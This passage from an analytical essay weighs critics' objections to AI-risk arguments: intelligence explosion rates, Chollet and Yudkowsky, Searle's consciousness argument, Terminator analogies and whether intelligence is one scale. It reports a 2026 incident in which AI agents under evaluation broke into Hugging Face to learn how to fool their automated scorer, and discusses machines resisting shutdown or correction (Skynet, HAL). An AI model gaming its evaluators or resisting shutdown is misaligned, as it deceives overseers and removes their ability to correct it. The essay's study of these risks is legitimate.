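- If I grows at a rate equal to log(I), it is about 24 at t = 10 and about 60 at t = 20.
- If I grows at a rate equal to I itself, it is about 44,000 at t = 10 and 970 million at t = 20. This is exponential growth.
- If I grows at a rate equal to I², it becomes infinite at t = 0.5. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

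All three machines improve themselves, and each improves faster as it gets better. The logarithmic rule comes from a Princeton CITP post, which argued that designing machines may be like playing chess, where extra ability brings smaller and smaller gains. Growth under that rule is barely faster than a straight line, so Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Neither the post nor Walsh nor Yampolskiy could establish which rule describes machine design.

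Walsh noted that many proponents predict only exponential growth, which is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He added that whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, because exponential growth is a straight line when measured by its logarithm. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a singularity requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new system takes at least a month to train, growth can be very fast but can't be singular. This limit offers little reassurance, because a catastrophe would not require infinite intelligence.

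### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet attacked the explosion directly, so the charge of attacking the wrong target fits him poorly. The theory he described has a "seed AI", slightly better than people at general problem-solving, that designs better AIs and leaves human intelligence "in the dust". In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted this as a fair subject, although by 2017 he preferred to talk more broadly about "capability gain". He was also glad that Chollet didn't spend the essay on Kurzweil. Chollet mentioned a science-fiction film in passing and placed the seed AI "in the near future", but his arguments depend on neither.

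Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, and he separately argued that human intelligence is mostly outside our heads, in books, tools, institutions and other people. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. If a superb brain were enough, he wrote, people with exceptional IQs would already have taken over the world. He concluded that because it took all of civilization to get anywhere near building an AI, a single AI shouldn't be able to build a better one by itself.

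Yudkowsky replied that comparing Einstein with other people reveals little because human brains are so alike. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. He argued that comparing humans with chimpanzees is more useful. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but nobody would conclude from this that humans can't reach the Moon.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a difference in brains can produce an enormous difference in power. But Chollet's person of 10,000 years ago had much the same brain as ours and couldn't reach the Moon either. Getting there also took a very long accumulation of knowledge. The main question is whether a machine could accumulate knowledge quickly, which the comparison doesn't settle.

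Yudkowsky's other example, Go, does bear on Chollet's argument. Human skill at Go is stored in civilization the way Chollet described, in records of old games and in masters who teach children. DeepMind's first AlphaGo program started from those records. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started without them, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human. So one machine can overtake knowledge that a civilization built up over generations.

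AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence against the claim that a machine must inherit its knowledge from civilization, but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. It didn't design its own successor, and Yudkowsky himself said that nothing like a seed AI was involved. It is also unclear how far Go generalises. A Go program has the exact rules and can play millions of games using only computing power, while someone developing a drug has to wait to see how patients respond. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and general human reasoning, and thought anyone who believed in such a line should say where it was.

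Chollet's other main argument is that bottlenecks keep self-improving loops from exploding. Such loops are everywhere, he wrote. Better robots make better robots, and larger empires have more soldiers with which to expand. Each time, some other part of the system becomes the limit, or an opposing force grows in response. He considered science the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and he thought its progress was roughly linear, with physics doing about as well from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

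Yudkowsky answered with the example of world GDP, which has grown exponentially even though everything the economy needs had to keep up or be replaced. This refutes Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system grows by a constant multiple. But it is not an example of an explosion, because an economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is slow enough for governments to react.

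Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single unified machine to have that problem. He also guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to share ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. Even with that 95% loss, a year of research would take about a week. Bottlenecks therefore support Chollet's conclusion only if they are severe enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, and he gave no estimate of how severe they are.

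In December 2017 the computer scientist Boaz Barak commented on Chollet's essay and took a middle position. Like Chollet, he doubted that intelligence alone gives anyone much influence over the world, citing the sad career of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought science was clearly accelerating, because each advance supplies tools for the next. Quantum physics helps people build computers, for example, and computer simulations help people do physics. He expected this to continue without anyone building an artificial genius. He also saw "a nontrivial chance" that people would create a technology that eventually destroys them. Barak disliked the usual description of AI risk, in which an AI becomes conscious and treats us as we treated the Neanderthals. Bostrom would not have accepted that description either.

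The argument over bottlenecks is now about AI research itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two bottlenecks, limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new system, and finds plausible ways around both. In its model, the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, without extra computing power. That result comes from a model rather than from observing an AI improve itself. A claim that AI is already improving itself may also mean much less than Chollet's "seed AI". The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" even when people still do almost all the work.

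### If there is no explosion

Even if all of these arguments succeed and AI never improves itself faster than people can follow, superhuman AI could still arrive by the critics' own accounts. Walsh expected it within decades, though he thought we might have to "program much of this painfully ourselves". Chollet thought civilization might eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single person. A slow arrival would remove the sudden lead on which much of Bostrom's case depends, but it would not ensure that the machine had the right goal.

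The river controller can illustrate the benefit of slow progress. If its pump can draw 20 units at first and gains one unit of capacity a year, which is linear progress of the kind Chollet saw in science, nothing goes wrong for twenty years. Then the people downstream begin to suffer, and the true value of the arrangement falls to zero almost fifteen years later. The controller draws as much as it can throughout. Fifteen years is plenty of time to turn down a pump, provided that somebody measures the river and the factory's owners will accept less output.

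Some of the critics' arguments imply a limit on how capable AI can become, as well as on how fast it improves. Chollet claimed that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. If machines can never become much more capable than people, they may never be able to defeat people's attempts to correct them, and the risk mostly disappears, however fast they improve.

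Walsh didn't go that far, because he saw no reason to think that human intelligence is either close to the limit or far below it. Even if a single machine couldn't become much more intelligent than a person, many machines could still pose a problem. Barak, who shared Chollet's doubts about lone geniuses, thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. Chollet's point about people with exceptional IQs doesn't address that case, because it compares individuals.

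## Malice, Terminator scenarios and consciousness

Walsh and Chollet argued about how far and how fast AI can improve. Other critics argued that a machine would need something like a human inner life before it could threaten anyone, and they often imagined a machine that resembled a film robot. Film robots usually combine three properties that could occur separately: hostile motives, inner experience (it feels like something to be one), and a body.

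The misaligned-optimizer argument doesn't need hostile motives. The river controller ruined the people downstream without having any attitude towards them. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a list of misconceptions from a think tank that works on the risk, points out that people who build a dam on top of an anthill don't generally hate ants. A machine that blocks its own shutdown acts against its operators, and this might look like hostility to them, but it does so because a shutdown would reduce its output. The controller harms only people who depend on something it uses or who try to stop it, whereas a machine that hated people would go looking for them.

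Inner experience is a harder case. Premise 1 is that machines will pursue goals, and "pursue" can mean two things. A person who pursues a goal usually feels a wish for it. A heat-seeking missile pursues an aircraft only in the sense that it keeps steering towards it, whatever the pilot does. The argument requires only the second meaning. The Future of Life Institute used the missile example, remarking that someone being chased by one would hardly be comforted by the thought that machines can't have goals. Whether a machine without inner experience could steer as flexibly as a person is a question of fact that the missile example doesn't settle.

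The machine needs some way to act on the world, but it doesn't need arms or legs. The Future of Life Institute thought an internet connection would be enough, since a clever and wealthy system could pay or manipulate people to do the physical work. Cegłowski disagreed in Idle Words. He said that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a cat carrier despite his overpowering advantage in intelligence, and that an AI on a server would likewise have to get its way by talking. This is a real objection to premise 5, that a machine could defeat people's attempts to correct it, and it doesn't assume any robots. But it doesn't address the institute's point about paying people, since Hawking could have paid someone to put the cat in the carrier.

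### Brooks and Searle in 2014

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks, who had founded robot companies, including the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers worried about malevolent AI to relax. He thought they had confused recent progress in machine learning with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". A deep-learning system could pick out cats in videos without knowing what a cat is, and nothing in the method gave it intentions or "wants". Brooks argued that a machine would need intent and an understanding of human goals to be evil towards people. To succeed, it would also need hands or other tools better than ours and enough insight into people to outwit them. He expected all this to take centuries.

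In its reply to Brooks and Searle, MIRI accused both of matching Bostrom to a stereotype of evil-robot panic. This is only half fair to Brooks, who didn't name Bostrom in the article and was answering the press and prominent people "in tech but not AI". But he did describe MIRI as a place whose researchers worried about "evil AI", which was wrong about MIRI, though it fit the newspaper coverage.

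Brooks's best example, the Roomba, works against his argument. He used it to show how far robots were from wishing anyone harm, since it has no concept of people and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. But the Roomba is safe because it is a small vacuum cleaner. A machine with the same indifference and a great deal of power would be much more like the one Bostrom worried about.

Brooks's requirement that the machine understand people holds up better. A system that didn't understand its operators would struggle to stop them from correcting it. If that understanding is centuries away, premise 5 will stay false for a long time, whether or not the argument assumes malice.

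The philosopher John Searle made the more careful argument. His review of *Superintelligence*, "What Your Computer Can't Know", appeared in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. He was already famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers may be convincing, but the person understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. His case against Bostrom can be set out in steps:

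1. A calculator goes through a series of electrical states. These amount to a computation only because conscious people interpret them as one.
2. A computer model of a brain simulates the brain without duplicating what it does, just as a computer model of a heart pumps no blood. Running the right program therefore doesn't make a computer conscious.
3. Without consciousness, there are no real beliefs, desires or motives.
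4. If the worry is that a malicious superintelligence will destroy us, its malice has to be real.
5. So superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger.

Philosophers have disputed the first three steps for decades. Searle himself allowed that an artificial brain made of some other substance might really be conscious, just as an artificial heart really pumps without muscle tissue. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) dismissed the first step as something like a semantic quibble and took the real question to be how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential. The argument fails at step 4 however these disputes are resolved.

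Bostrom's worry didn't depend on malice. MIRI pointed out that he had called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He had also written in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Searle mentioned neither passage, although he, unlike the Edge commenters, was reviewing the book. He is proponents' clearest example of a critic refuting a claim that Bostrom had explicitly set aside.

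Searle conceded that a computer can fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess without being conscious. He also found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill every human they recognised. So he accepted that unconscious machines could kill us all, and denied only that they might set out to do it on their own.

Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarised the resulting view that computers have no will, so they are dangerous only if people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. If misuse has to be deliberate, this claim is false, because fires and reactors also kill people by accident. If misuse includes giving a powerful machine a badly chosen goal, then Bostrom's scenario is a case of misuse, and Searle has conceded that it is dangerous.

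### Three replies to Searle

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014), arguing that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, so whether the machine is conscious is irrelevant. He noted that self-driving cars can already hurt people, which is why Google had put so much effort into making its cars safe. This deals with step 4, but Searle could still reply that a car follows a program somebody wrote.

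In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström argued that a machine could form new goals without being conscious. He granted the Chinese room for the sake of argument and gave the machine only "z-desires" (z for zombie), which produce all the behaviour of desires without any experience. His example is a chess program that adjusts how it values positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to put a high value on having both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, and it will then keep moving them there even though no programmer told it to. It has formed a new z-desire in the service of its original one, to win.

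Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making machine that comes to treat people as an obstacle relies on the same step, from a given goal to a subgoal that nobody chose. Häggström's chess example shows that this step doesn't require consciousness. It doesn't show that a machine could carry out the subgoal against human opposition, because a chess program can only move pieces.

MIRI took its example from Searle's review. Searle had denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov, literally played chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would want to know which positions it tends to bring about and how good it is at reaching them, and wouldn't much care whether it was really playing chess.

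MIRI's other case was real. In 2012, faulty code in the trading algorithms of a firm called Knight Capital made millions of trades that nobody had intended, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The case is very strong evidence that software can do great harm without malice. It also illustrates well Wiener's point about machines that act faster than their owners can find out what they are doing. It isn't evidence for instrumental convergence, though, because the code mainly ruined its owner and didn't try to gain resources or prevent anyone from switching it off.

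### The later critics

By 2016 this mistake had become much rarer. Walsh, Etzioni, Kelly and Chollet argued about self-improvement, dates or the nature of intelligence. Floridi mocked a "Terminator-like" fear, but he argued that the machine was implausible. Brooks still joked in his 2017 essay that grumpy machines would arrive long before evil ones, but his point was that such machines would come gradually and people would have time to adapt, which is an argument about takeoff speed.

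Cegłowski represented Bostrom's argument accurately on malice but added a step in which the machine becomes sentient. In his talk, a computer running a paperclip factory "becomes sentient", improves itself to godlike powers and fills the universe with paperclips. He also described one of Bostrom's scenarios as beginning with a program that has become sentient. Bostrom's argument has no such step. In the talk, the machine kills people "not because it's evil" but because it can use the iron in their blood. Cegłowski did call such machines "evil by default", but explained that he meant it in the way a plant on an alien planet would probably be poisonous by default. He also compared the machine to a genie that is neither stupid nor malicious but grants wishes too literally.

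His retelling would still make sense if the added sentience were removed from both passages, and his objections about vague definitions, insecure software and the slow pace of learning would be unaffected. A few of his jokes do depend on it, such as the one about a sentient advertising system that drives itself off a cliff, but there the machine's feelings make it less dangerous. His closing remark that the pressing ethical questions "are not about machines becoming self-aware" would give a listener the wrong idea of Bostrom's book, but he doesn't use it as a reason to reject the book.

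One critic from 2016, Michael Chorost, did base his argument on feelings. He wrote in *Slate* that until an AI has feelings, "it's going to be unable to want to do anything at all", which would make it harmless. Once it does want things, he continued, people will be able to reward and punish it, so it will have to learn a moral sense to survive among them.

Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, a reply for the Future of Life Institute, attacked both halves of the argument. Conn argued that a superintelligent machine could learn, as children do, that one way to avoid punishment is to avoid getting caught. On whether machines can want things, Conn noted that Microsoft Office marks spelling mistakes without caring about spelling, but this is a weak example because a spell-checker isn't pursuing anything. Conn's other example is better. A robot with orders to reach a destination will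 look for another route if its path is blocked, even though it has no emotional attachment to getting there.

Of the eight critics just mentioned, only Chorost makes an argument that depends on a machine needing feelings to be dangerous. When Dafoe and Russell denied in MIT Technology Review that the risk requires a malevolent consciousness, they were fairly correcting "misrepresentations in the media", but Etzioni's survey contained no such misrepresentation. The charge that critics were attacking the idea of malicious or conscious robots fits 2014 well but is mostly wrong about the critics of 2016 and 2017 as a group.

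### Skynet's motives

Proponents have usually insisted that the risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. In 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the film's robots as developing "a deep loathing for humanity" and called the idea ridiculous. The pseudonymous blogger skluug replied in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) that Skynet doesn't loathe anyone.

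In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the sequel, Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Skluug observed that this is instrumental convergence, because Skynet attacks people who could stop it. Skluug also suggested that people who remember a hateful machine may be thinking of *The Matrix*.

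One of the films Brooks listed in 2014 as earlier versions of the fear of malevolent AI also shows a threat that doesn't require hatred. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL turns on a spacecraft's crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Brooks summarised such plots as a computer deciding that humans can't be trusted to run things, which is a judgement about who would get in the way. He called the motive evil, but proponents could have used it to illustrate their own argument.

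The comparison has limits, and skluug admitted several. Most of the film is about a time-travelling cyborg. Its war between people and machines is roughly even, whereas a superintelligence would presumably win easily, so skluug said the real risk might be "worse than Terminator". Some proponents also expect a more gradual loss of control, with no single machine like Skynet. In the sequel, Skynet becomes "self-aware" shortly before the operators panic, so a viewer could easily conclude that consciousness was the danger. Cegłowski's retelling of the paperclip story has the same sequence.

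The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper, took skluug's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thought Skynet's decision to launch the missiles, which happens offscreen, was a decent introduction to the risk, but that the android fights that fill most of the running time had nothing to do with it. The films leave Skynet's original goal vague, but Yglesias presumed it had been told to eliminate threats and came to see everybody as a threat. With that addition, the story has a badly specified goal as well as a machine that resists shutdown.

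Skluug suspected that proponents reject the Terminator comparison mainly because the film seems silly and they don't want to seem silly too. But they may simply be tired of newspapers illustrating articles about AI risk with pictures of the killer robot, which Yudkowsky said in 2018 annoyed people on every side of the issue. Those pictures show the robot's body, which is the part of the film that Bostrom's argument can most easily do without.

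If skluug is right about Skynet, a critic who mentions the Terminator hasn't necessarily misunderstood the argument for AI risk. It depends on what the critic disputes. Floridi's objection, that nobody knows how to build such a machine, applies equally to the machine Bostrom describes. "Don't Fear the Terminator", a later article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is about whether a machine would have any drive to dominate, much as Pinker's comment on Edge was. A critic who objects only that machines can't hate us has misunderstood the argument and, if skluug is right, the film as well.

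### Whether goals need more than computation

The critics have a better argument than the one about malice. Planning months ahead, understanding other people and holding on to a purpose may all depend on something that brains have and computers lack, perhaps consciousness or the direct understanding of the world that Brooks wanted. If so, nobody could build a dangerous goal-pursuing machine out of ordinary computers, and premise 1 would fail.

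MIRI's reply accepted that, since nobody knows what consciousness is for, an AI might need human-like consciousness to match people's ability to plan or to model other minds. The evidence in 2014 also supported the critics more than it did later. The most impressive AI systems then classified images, and Brooks thought the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world.

This argument is easy to confuse with Searle's, but its conclusion is different. Searle said that a computer that outwits us wouldn't *really* want anything. The better argument is that the computer won't outwit us. Only the second should reassure anybody, and it is a prediction that could turn out false. Searle couldn't easily have used it because, according to Häggström, he had admitted that a computer program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Brooks had made no such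 admission. He wrote "Maybe, but perhaps not" about whether brains and computation are the same thing.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tested both arguments in July 2026. About 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks took part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could fool it. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents had no bodies, and the investigators identified their motive from their messages and written reasoning without having to decide whether the agents felt anything. The investigators relied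 heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the enormous record, so their finding is a judgement about the general pattern and may not hold for every agent. The agents worked together for days toward a goal that nobody wanted them to have, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers can't hold on to a purpose. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, and it doesn't show that such agents could defeat a determined effort to stop them. The absence of malice did little to reassure Cotra (2026), who in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* had expected to find agents stealing answers to their tests and judged the incident far more severe, partly because of what the agents were trying to do.

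## Intelligence as a single scale

Kelly thought the phrase "smarter than humans" had no meaning. If he was right, proponents are not afraid of anything definite. Cegłowski, Lawrence and Chollet had related doubts, but each attacked a different assumption.

### Kelly's many kinds of mind

Kelly's 2017 essay disputed five assumptions, including that AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours and that intelligence can expand without limit. He answered that people don't have general-purpose minds either, and that every dimension of thought has a limit, which people may already have reached. His main complaint was that Bostrom drew intelligence as a single line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were loudness in decibels.

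Kelly asked readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale of intelligence. Zoologists have no measurement that would do this. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better at arithmetic than a person. Kelly expected engineers to build many new kinds of mind, each strong in some ways and weak in others, because no design can be best at everything. The result would be "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", a reference to the period over 500 million years ago when many new kinds of animal appeared.

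He illustrated this with a list of twenty-six possible minds, but two of the entries weaken his point. One is a mind that can create "a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which is Good's intelligence explosion. If one mind can be greater than another, people can rank at least some minds. Another is a human mind that simply works faster. It would match a person at every mental task and do better whenever there was a deadline, so people could call it smarter without a single scale.

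Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale either. It requires a machine to be much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field," which involves many separate comparisons. Kelly also had an answer to this version. He argued that trade-offs will stop any one machine from doing everything better than we do. That is a prediction about engineering, and if it is correct, the phrase "smarter than humans" is still meaningful but false of every machine.

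A blog post replying to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that trade-offs exist but argues that human brains are subject to many that a machine could avoid. For example, a brain has to run on little energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A machine would have its own constraints, but it could be far from perfect at everything and still be well ahead of people at whatever mattered.

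### Cegłowski's processors and Lawrence's tasks

Cegłowski, in Idle Words, suspected believers in superintelligence of assuming that a smarter mind can imitate a less intelligent one, as a fast computer can imitate a slower one of any design by simulating it step by step. He doubted this, since people are much more intelligent than cats and still can't think like them. He also wondered whether anyone can maximise intelligence, since human intelligence might be a compromise and a much smarter mind might be "crippled by existential despair". A smarter mind that couldn't think like us could still be dangerous, though, because people have wiped out many species without learning to think like them.

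Lawrence complained in his review that Bostrom never defines intelligence. He himself defined it as using information to make decisions that save energy. After Rob Bensinger of MIRI and another reader told him this was sloppy, he clarified that he meant energy saved in pursuing a given task. Otherwise, the most intelligent decision would usually be to do nothing. The corrected definition makes intelligence relative to the task, so a chess program can be more intelligent than its owner at chess without being better at running a shop.

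This definition is compatible with Bostrom's, since a machine could be ahead at nearly every task on a list. Lawrence argued separately against that possibility. Computers exchange gigabits per second while people exchange only bits, so people have had to become good at modelling one another's minds. If emotional intelligence comes from that limit, a machine without the limit might never have it, and no machine would outperform people in every respect. This is much better than the objection about the missing definition, but it applies only to abilities that depend on slow communication, and Lawrence himself tended to agree with Bostrom that the limits of intelligence are far above ours.

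### No free lunch

Chollet made the boldest claim, that general intelligence doesn't exist, and he thought a theorem proved it. David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no free lunch* theorem for search in 1997. It concerns methods that look for good values of an unknown function by evaluating one point at a time. Suppose there are finitely many points and finitely many possible values, and no method evaluates the same point twice. Then for any two methods a and b, any number of evaluations m, and any list d of m observed values:

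Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Each sum runs over every possible function f. If every function is equally likely, both methods have the same chance of producing any given list of values, so neither can beat the other on average, even if one picks its points at random.

Chollet's version was that no algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. This is accurate if "across" means an average that counts every possible problem equally. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky objected to using that average. The vast majority of possible problems have no pattern at all, while the world people live in is full of patterns. He put several ways of predicting coin flips in order, from less general to more general, including these:

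- A fixed guess always gives heads a probability of 0.73.
- Laplace's rule learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 0.67.
- A person can also see patterns. If those 225 flips were heads, heads, tails, repeated 75 times, a person would be nearly certain of the next flip, while Laplace's rule would stay at about 0.67.

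Suppose each has watched a few hundred flips and then always bets on the side it considers likelier. This is the share of bets each would win:

| Source of the flips | Fixed guess | Laplace's rule | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Heads, heads, tails, repeated | 67% | 67% | Nearly 100% |

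The same example can illustrate the theorem's counterpart for prediction. After the 225 patterned flips, the next three can fall in eight ways. The person predicts heads, heads, tails, and the fixed guess is heads every time. Across all eight possibilities, each gets 12 of the 24 flips right, the same as the average for random guessing. The person does better if the pattern continues, but worse if it reverses to tails, tails, heads, when the person gets none right and the fixed guess gets one.

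Chollet's conclusion requires a pattern's continuation and its reversal to count equally, but anyone who has just watched the pattern repeat 75 times has good reason to give continuation more weight. People have also walked on the Moon, even though they do no better than random guessers by the average used in the no free lunch theorem.

Yudkowsky called his ranking "informal", and it is less exact than the table suggests. A real person who sometimes bets on tails because tails feels due will win less than 73% of the time on the first coin, and so do worse than Laplace's rule. The ranking also works only where one method is at least as good as another nearly everywhere. It refutes Chollet's use of the theorem but doesn't rank Kelly's parrot and octopus.

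Yann LeCun made the same argument on a podcast in December 2025. He said general intelligence makes no sense as a concept because human intelligence is specialised, and gave chess as an example of something people are bad at. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, though he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. The same distinction applies to Chollet's theorem, which rules out a mind that beats chance on the average of all possible problems but allows one that is good at most problems that arise in the real world.

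### The parody about size

Twenty-four days before Kelly's essay, Garfinkel, Brundage and seven colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), an April Fools' paper that applied the sceptics' arguments to physical size. It gave seven "proofs" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that the fear of large machines is an evolved anxiety common among "alpha males". Another is that machines can never be *truly* large because nobody has solved "the hard problem of largeness".

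The second of the seven arguments, on the meaninglessness of "human-level largeness", is closest to Kelly's objection. Largeness could mean height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Nobody who talks about supersized machines has picked one, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. According to a footnote, lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

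The joke works against the argument that because there are many ways to measure intelligence, machines can't surpass people. There are also many ways to measure size, but a cargo ship is larger than a person by every sensible measure.

But the parody is unfair to Kelly, because height, volume and weight have agreed units and usually rise together, and he disputed that mental skills do. Readers laugh because they have seen cargo ships, but in 2017 nobody had seen a machine that exceeded human thought the way a cargo ship exceeds a person in size. Kelly also never claimed that machines couldn't surpass us. He expected them to exceed us "in many dimensions".

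### A machine that isn't smarter overall

Russell thought AI could still be dangerous even if Kelly was right that intelligence isn't a single scale. He agreed that people can't be strictly ranked by intelligence, and that it is meaningless to ask whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than Google's search engine. But he argued that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell called this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because we allow it.

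An invented list of skills, scored out of 10, makes the same point about machines:

| Skill | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 8 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 8 |
| Hacking | 5 | 8 |
| Handling objects | 5 | 1 |
| Cooking | 5 | 1 |
| Writing poetry | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 27 |

The machine has a lower total and loses half of the comparisons, so it isn't smarter overall, and giving poetry more weight could put it further behind. It would still be dangerous if it had a badly specified goal, because planning, persuasion and hacking are the skills it would use to stop people from correcting it.

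So premise 5, that a machine could defeat attempts to correct it, requires the machine to be ahead only in the skills that decide whether it succeeds. *There are no free lunches* reaches the same conclusion by counting only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world, but says that nobody knows very well which skills those are.

That gap gives Kelly a better argument than the one about meaning. If a machine needs all six skills to defeat people, a score of 1 for handling objects would stop it, however high its other scores. But the low score wouldn't stop a machine that could pay people to handle objects for it, as the Future of Life Institute suggested. A weakness in some other skill that nobody has listed might still stop it.

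Uneven abilities can also make a machine harder to judge. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as having "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error that users can't easily locate. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. An operator who tested the machine in the table only on cooking and poetry would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

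### Why an explosion needs more

The machine in the table could be dangerous even if its scores never changed. An intelligence explosion also requires each gain to make the machine better at producing the next one.

Lawrence's review gives an example in which this works. Engineers long ago built machine tools that could make more precise machine tools. Precision is a single quantity, measured as the tolerance of the finished parts, and it is also what the next round of toolmaking needs. Designing AI may not be so simple. In a hypothetical case, an AI takes 20 days to build a better version of itself, spending 10 deciding what to try and 10 writing the code.

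| Round | Both jobs get twice as fast | Only coding gets twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 20 days |
| 2 | 10 days | 15 days |
| 3 | 5 days | 12.5 days |
| 4 | 2.5 days | 11.25 days |

The AI's coding improves just as dramatically in the middle column as in the right-hand one. In the middle column, the rounds shrink so quickly that, in theory, all of them finish within 40 days. In the right-hand column, every round takes at least 10 days, and the AI has completed only two by day 40.

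An explosion therefore needs either one underlying quantity or a group of skills that rise together. General intelligence or skill at AI research would be enough. But for the explosion to be dangerous to anyone outside the field, the machine's gains in AI research would also have to carry over to skills like planning and persuasion. Kelly's objection is a much bigger problem for this last requirement than it was for the skill list.

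This is an even bigger problem for claims about speed. Kelly asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and they all agreed there was no metric for it. Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more complexity to reach, so exponential effort yields only steady progress.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a later essay, makes Kelly's point with better tools than he had. Test scores can usually rank AI models but can't measure the distance between them, just as scores of 6 and 4 out of 10 don't show that one pupil is 50% better at maths than another. The essay compares two popular graphs of AI progress, one of an index that combines many tests, which has risen in a nearly straight line, and one of the length of task that models can complete, which has risen exponentially. It concludes that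 both graphs show essentially the same progress on different scales.

So "AI capability is exploding" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit. A proponent can choose time, as in the table above, which gives the length of each round in days. People could then check whether the time between AI generations was shrinking without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### Do AI models' abilities rise together?

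Kelly wrote before anyone could test hundreds of general-purpose AI models on the same tasks. Psychologists had long done this with people, and found that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says a single factor accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. There is evidence of such a factor in mice too, but it compares mice with other mice, so it doesn't help rank them against squirrels.

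AI models behave similarly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different tests rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Tests from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as tests from the same category (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a system that gives each model a single capability number. This number predicts the model's test scores well, although the system's creators expected that one model could be better than another at coding but worse at understanding images.

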